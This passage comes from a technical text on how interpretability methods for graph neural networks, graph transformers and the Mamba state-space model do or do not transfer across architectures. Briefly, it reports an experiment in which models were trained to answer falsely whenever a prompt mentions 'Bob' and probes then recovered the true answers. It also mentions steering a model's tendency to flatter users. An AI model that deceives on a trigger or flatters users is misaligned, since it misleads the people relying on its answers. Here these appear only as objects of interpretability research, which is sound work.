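Some of these claims can hold while others fail, even within one architecture. When He and colleagues retrained their Bellman-Ford network from different starting weights, MINAR found circuits that did the same calculation with different neurons. The procedure and the finding carried over, but the first network's list of connections would have been useless in the others.

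CAVs have the same limitation, because two networks can store the same information in different coordinates. In an earlier example, a GNN summarised each molecule in two numbers, $(a_1, a_2)$, and the CAV for rings was (0.89, −0.45). For most molecules the gradient of the toxicity score was (1, 0), so the sensitivity was 0.89. Suppose a second network makes the same predictions but stores $(a_2, 2a_1)$. Its gradient for these molecules is (0, 0.5), and the old CAV gives a sensitivity of 0.5 × (−0.45) = −0.22. The sign is wrong, which matters because TCAV scores depend only on signs.

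Reusing the CAV therefore requires an alignment between the two activation spaces. We can run both networks on the same inputs and look for the matrix $M$ that best predicts the new activations $h'$ from the old ones:

$$\min_M \sum_x \big\| h'(x) - M\,h(x) \big\|^2$$

The translated CAV is $Mv$. In the example, $M$ swaps the two numbers and doubles $a_1$, so $Mv$ = (−0.45, 1.79) and the sensitivity is again 0.5 × 1.79 = 0.89.

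Real networks rarely match this well. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) compares two language models that use vectors of 768 and 512 numbers. A linear map from the larger space to the smaller one discards at least 256 dimensions, possibly including part of the concept. If we still have the concept examples, fitting a new CAV is easier and safer than mapping the old one.

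### Competing neighbours and skipped rounds

Repeating a procedure on a new architecture can also fail, because each tool relies on assumptions about how a network combines information. Suppose a node takes the maximum of the messages 5, 4.9 and 1. The edge gradients are 5, 0 and 0. Removing the first edge lowers the output by only 0.1, because the maximum is then 4.9. The gradient is 50 times the actual drop. The second edge has a gradient of 0, like the third, although removing it along with the first lowers the output by 4.

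The problem is usually milder when nodes hold long vectors, because the network takes the maximum separately at each position, and a neighbour that doesn't have the largest value at one position can have it at another.

The fast path search by He, Rafiey and colleagues assumes that every edge goes from one round to the next, so it misses the shortcuts that skip connections create. If such a shortcut contributes 5 to the output and the best ordinary walk contributes 3, the search returns the ordinary walk. Adding the shortcuts as extra edges would not create cycles in the graph, so a similar search could include them.

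### Attention weights are not edge importance

A graph attention network (GAT) multiplies each neighbour's transformed vector by an attention weight and adds up the results. The weights alone are unreliable as edge scores because a neighbour's contribution also depends on its transformed vector. For example, if one neighbour has a weight of 0.9 and a transformed value of 0, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10, they contribute 0 and 1, so the neighbour with less attention provides the entire result.

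With several layers, we also have to combine each edge's weights. Researchers have often just averaged them. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, argue that this ignores where an edge lies in the computation. Their method, GATT, follows every route from the edge to the target node and multiplies the attention weights along it:

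$$\phi^{v}_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(m+1)}\big]_{vj}\; \alpha^{(m)}_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha^{(m)}_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge from $i$ to $j$ in layer $m$, and $A^{(m)}$ is the table of all attention weights in that layer. The bracketed term is the total attention that reaches $j$ from the target $v$ through the later layers. In the last layer, it is 1 if $j$ is the target and 0 otherwise.

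In one example, an edge from node 40 to the target, node 27, has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. Information that arrives through this edge in the first layer must then pass through node 27's edge to itself, which has a weight of 0.25. The edge's score is therefore 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475.

Suppose a more distant edge, from node 70 to node 40, has a weight of 0.8 in both layers. Averaging gives it a score of 0.8 and the nearer edge, from node 40 to the target, a score of 0.575. However, information from node 70 reaches the target only through the nearer edge, which has a weight of 0.25 in the second layer. GATT therefore gives the distant edge a score of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and ranks it below the nearer one.

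Shin and colleagues tested the scores by reducing the attention to one edge at a time and measuring the drop in the network's confidence. The table shows the correlation between the scores and these drops for two-layer networks, including GATv2, a revised version of GAT.

| | GAT, Cora | GATv2, Cora | GAT, seven datasets | GATv2, seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0.05 to 0.27 |
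| Average attention | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.08 to 0.37 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

The repair works well on GAT but much less well on GATv2, which differs only in how it calculates attention. On Cora, GATT still identified most of the edges whose reduction changed GATv2's prediction, with an AUROC of 0.96.

The test itself may explain part of the gap. It is meant to reduce attention to an edge by setting the edge's raw score to 0 before the network converts the scores to weights that sum to 1. If the score was negative, this increases attention instead. For example, if three neighbours have raw scores of 0, 0 and −2, setting the third score to 0 raises that neighbour's share of the attention from 6% to 33%. GAT shrinks negative scores to a fifth of their size at the end of the calculation, so the −2 would become −0.4 and the share would rise only from 25% to 33%. GATv2 applies this shrinking earlier, so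 its final scores can be strongly negative.

GATT also ignores the size of the transformed vectors, so it would still give a high score to a neighbour that contributes nothing.

### Graph transformers

A GAT computes attention only along the edges of the input graph, while a *graph transformer* usually computes it between all pairs of nodes. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a transformer is equivalent to a GNN on a fully connected graph. For a molecule with 23 atoms, each attention head therefore has 23 × 23 = 529 weights, although the molecule has only 22 bonds if it contains no rings.

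When attention connects every pair of nodes, the model needs another way to take in the input graph. One design adds a bonus to each pair's attention score, equal to 1 divided by the distance between the two nodes in the graph. If we delete one bond from a ring of five atoms, the distances of three pairs change, but the two atoms that shared the bond can still attend to each other. Suppressing the attention between those two atoms leaves the other two pairs alone, so scores for bonds and scores for pairs measure different things.

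Many programs calculate distances or other descriptions of position before the network runs, so a gradient that stops at the network's inputs also misses any effect a bond has through these descriptions.

El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, studied where the information goes. They averaged the attention weights over the heads in each layer, then multiplied the layers' matrices:

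$$A_{\text{total}} = A^{(2)} A^{(1)}$$

If node $i$ gives 0.5 of its attention to $j$ in the second layer, and $j$ gives 0.8 to $k$ in the first, this route adds 0.4 to the score from $k$ to $i$. These scores form an *attention graph* that can be compared with the input graph.

One study used seven datasets to train four types of model, ranging from a GCN-like model with fixed weights on the input edges to one with unrestricted attention between all nodes. When a model could attend to any node, its attention graph tended not to resemble the input graph. On datasets where linked nodes often belong to different classes, models with similar accuracy had clearly different attention graphs.

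This is good evidence that attention need not follow input edges, but weaker evidence about influence. These models add each node's old vector to the attention output, but the product of attention matrices omits this addition. In a one-layer model, a node that gives all its attention to others would get a score of 0 for its own features, even if they determined the prediction. The models were also small, with one or two layers and one or two heads.

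*Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?* (Bismuth, 2026) tested whether the most-attended atoms matter in two models: GRIT, which relies only on attention, and GraphGPS, which also passes messages along bonds. Both models predicted a property of small molecules with similar errors. Bismuth removed all attention to the most-attended atom, did the same for a random atom, and divided the first resulting error by the second.

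| Model | Error before removal | Heads that concentrate on the same atom | Error ratio, most-attended to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 0.064 | 9% | 2.06 ± 0.79 |
| GraphGPS | 0.072 | 42% | 1.01 ± 0.02 |
| GraphGPS without message passing | 0.200 | 51% | 1.11 ± 0.09 |

In GraphGPS, many attention heads concentrate on one atom, but that atom matters no more than a random one. An attention map of GraphGPS would therefore be misleading, while one of GRIT would be at least somewhat informative. Message passing along bonds is not the main reason, since the attended atom still matters only about as much as a random one when message passing is removed.

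Bismuth traces the concentration of attention to how a model calculates its attention scores. GraphGPS uses a dot product, which can grow without limit as the attended atom's vector gets longer, while GRIT's score levels off. Replacing only GRIT's score with a dot product raised the share of heads concentrating on one atom from 9% to 68%. The change also made the model much less accurate, but other versions with matched accuracy showed a similar difference. These results all come from molecules, and GRIT was the only model tested whose score levels off.

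Some graph transformers raise another problem for explanations because they describe each node's position using eigenvectors, whose signs are arbitrary. On rings of identical atoms, one such model put 99.9% of its attention on a single atom, although nothing in the molecule distinguishes that atom from the rest. Renumbering the atoms and recomputing the explanation is therefore a useful check for these models. It is less useful for Crabbé and van der Schaar's network, which was almost certain to pass.

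### Graphs inside a prompt

Some architectures have no number for each edge to take a gradient with respect to. Guo and colleagues left two systems out of their comparison of saliency with random edges because these systems did not provide the same per-edge gradient as the others. One was LLaGA, which connects a graph to a language model.

If we write the road map as text, a road becomes a line of several tokens, such as "The road from s to a has length 2", and none of those tokens is a message that an edge mask could multiply. We can sum gradient times input over the line, but halving its token embeddings does not describe half a road.

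Occlusion still works, because we can delete the line from the prompt and see whether the answer changes, but the model might also respond to the order of the lines or the length of the prompt. We can measure these effects by shuffling the lines and deleting irrelevant ones. Causal tracing is easier to adapt, because we can change "length 2" to "length 6" and copy internal states between the two runs, as in the original road-map experiment.

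### Recurrent and state-space models

The causal tracing and CAV methods for language models were mostly developed on transformers, in which each token can attend directly to earlier ones. Recurrent models instead compress all the earlier text into a state of fixed size. Mamba, a *state-space model*, updates its state $h_t$ at each token as follows:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

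Here $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $y_t$ is its output. The matrices $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input, so the input can affect which information the model keeps or discards.

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tried three transformer interpretability techniques on two recurrent models, Mamba and RWKV. They refitted each technique on the new models, so they were testing whether the procedures transfer.

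The first technique steers a model by adding the difference between its average activations on two sets of examples. Taking this difference is also the simplest way to make a CAV. The technique changed the probability of a behaviour by up to 0.15 in Mamba and up to 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. For some behaviours, such as flattering the user, it had little or no effect in either model.

The second tool reads a prediction of the next word from each layer. With a trained linear map for each layer, the predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers. In Mamba's earliest layers, however, even the trained maps returned the input words instead of predicting the next word. This happened because Mamba uses the same matrix to turn words into vectors and vectors back into words, not because it is recurrent.

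To test the third technique, Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer falsely whenever a prompt mentioned "Bob". Linear classifiers trained on other prompts could still recover the correct answers from the activations, with AUROC above 70%. These results are encouraging for CAVs but give no evidence about circuits, because none of the three techniques traces how a model's components work together.

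#### Relevance propagation in Mamba

Layer-wise relevance propagation requires the relevance scores to keep the same total as they pass backwards through the network. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) found in *MambaLRP* that the simplest version, which equals gradient times input, violates this rule at three of Mamba's components.

| Component | Example | Output | Gradient times input | After the repair |
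|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU | $x$ times the logistic function of $x$, at $x = 2$ | 1.76 | 2.18 | 1.76 |
| State update | $0.5x \cdot h + x$, at $h = 4$ and $x = 1$ | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Gate, which multiplies two signals | $2x \cdot 3x$, at $x = 1$ | 6 | 12 | 6 |

The repair treats the logistic function in SiLU, the matrices in the state update, and half of the gate's output as constants in the backward pass. The totals then match except for small differences caused by constant terms in the network. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report much better explanations with the repair than with plain gradient methods or unrepaired relevance propagation. The same rules apply to other architectures with multiplicative gates.

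Scores can add up to the correct total even when an individual score differs from the effect of removing that input. In the state update, $x$ also controls how much of the old state is kept. Setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 0, but the repaired score for $x$ is only 1, and the other 2 go to the old state. MambaLRP could therefore give too low a score to a word whose main role is to make the model keep or discard information about earlier words.

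#### Causal tracing in Mamba

The equations also imply that causal tracing can find an effect at a step whose input was never corrupted. Suppose $A_t$ is always 0.5, $B_t$ is always 1, and the inputs are 4, 2 and 1. The states are then 4, 4 and 3. If we corrupt the first input to 0, the states become 0, 2 and 2. Restoring the second state to 4 brings the third back to 3, so the second state has an effect of 1 on the third.

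The recurrent state contains information from all earlier tokens, so patching it shows when the information was present but not which token supplied it. To find the token, we should patch the layer's inputs. We can also calculate one token's contribution to a later state. For the first token, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1, which equals the difference between the two final states. In a full model, corrupting one token can also change the matrices at later tokens, which complicates the calculation.

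#### Do the two architectures learn the same features?

Nagaraj and colleagues looked for recurring findings by comparing Mamba-130m with the transformer Pythia-70m. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. For each of Mamba's 12,288 features, they searched Pythia's 32,768 features for the best match on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They scored matches by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens where both features are active divided by the number where at least one is.

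They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features are strongly aligned with a Pythia feature, but they count any similarity above 0.35 as strong. The highest similarity for any pair was 0.41. If two features are each active on 100 tokens, a similarity of 0.41 means they share about 58. They chose the threshold after seeing the data and had no random baseline. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens would have a similarity of about 0.33.

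The unequal dictionaries make the result harder to interpret. Pythia's larger dictionary makes a good match by luck more likely. Mamba's smaller one may also force unrelated patterns into the same feature, such as one that responded to web addresses, hyphens and foreign words in capitals. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also suggest that causal tracing is likely to transfer to state-space models, but they did not test this, and features that are active on the same tokens can have different effects on the output.

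*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, lists transferring tools beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

### Which assumption fails where?

Readers can use the table as a checklist before applying a tool to a new architecture. The second row comes from Di Mauro and colleagues' work on removing edges.

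| Assumption | Where it fails | Symptom | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message affects the result | Minimum or maximum aggregation | Losing neighbours get a gradient of zero | Remove edges in groups |
| An edge's effect does not depend on which other edges exist | GCN, GAT, mean aggregation | Deleting an edge and silencing its message give different scores | Choose the removal that fits the question |
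| Attention measures importance | GAT, GATv2, GraphGPS | High scores for nodes that contribute little | GATT for GAT, or removal |
| Information moves one round at a time | Skip connections | The path search misses shortcuts | Add the shortcuts to the graph |
| Information follows the input edges | Graph transformers | Unconnected nodes influence each other | Score input edges and node pairs separately |
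| Each edge has a number to differentiate | Graphs inside a prompt | No edge gradient | Delete or change the edge's description |
| Gradient times input adds up to the output | Gates and input-dependent states | Inflated totals | MambaLRP's rules |
| A state belongs to one token | Recurrent and state-space models | Patching a state restores information from many tokens | Patch the layer's inputs |

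### Are some architectures harder to explain?

Many early comparisons tested only one type of GNN, so they could not show what breaks when an explanation method is moved to another architecture. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022) therefore tested twelve explanation methods on eight message-passing architectures in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*. He, Rafiey and colleagues report that GIN was substantially harder to explain than the simpler GCN in that study.

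However, GIN is sometimes easier to explain than GAT. Proszewska and Siddharth applied integrated gradients to both and measured how well the explanations matched the known answers. On BA-2motifs, GIN scored 0.51 and GAT 0.26. On a set of molecules, the scores were much closer, at 0.78 and 0.73. In Guo and colleagues' benchmark, saliency beat random edges by similar margins on GCN and GAT but by a much larger margin on GraphSAGE.

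Even a small change in architecture can affect which method does best. Shin and colleagues tested PGExplainer, which trains a second network to select important edges, on three-layer versions of GAT and GATv2. When the task was to find house motifs, its AUROC fell from 0.83 on GAT to 0.50 on GATv2, which is no better than chance. When the task was to find infection paths, it rose from 0.72 to 0.82. A ranking of explanation methods on one architecture is therefore a poor guide to how they rank on another. Ranking architectures by a single method is unreliable for the same reason.

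### Why equally accurate models can have different maps

Suppose every toxic molecule in a dataset contains both a nitro group and a chlorine atom, and no harmless molecule contains either. One network can learn to detect the nitro group and another the chlorine. Both classify every molecule correctly, but a faithful saliency map highlights different atoms in each, so forcing the maps to agree would make at least one of them misrepresent its network.

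We can check whether such a difference is real by removing the atoms each map highlights and rerunning both networks. If it is real, removing the nitro group should change only the first network's prediction, and removing the chlorine should change only the second's. If removing the nitro group changes both predictions and removing the chlorine changes neither, the second network's map is probably wrong. The networks should also give different predictions for a molecule that has a nitro group but no chlorine.

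Different attention maps are weak evidence that two models reason differently. If two nodes hold the same vector, one model can attend to the first and another to the second, and both compute the same result. This may explain some of the variety that El and colleagues found among equally accurate models.

Two networks with equal accuracy can also compute different functions. Even if they agree on every test example, they can respond differently to small changes in the input, so their gradients can differ. Maps based on input gradients are guaranteed to match only if the networks give the same output for every possible input, as the two versions of the five-parameter Bellman-Ford network do.
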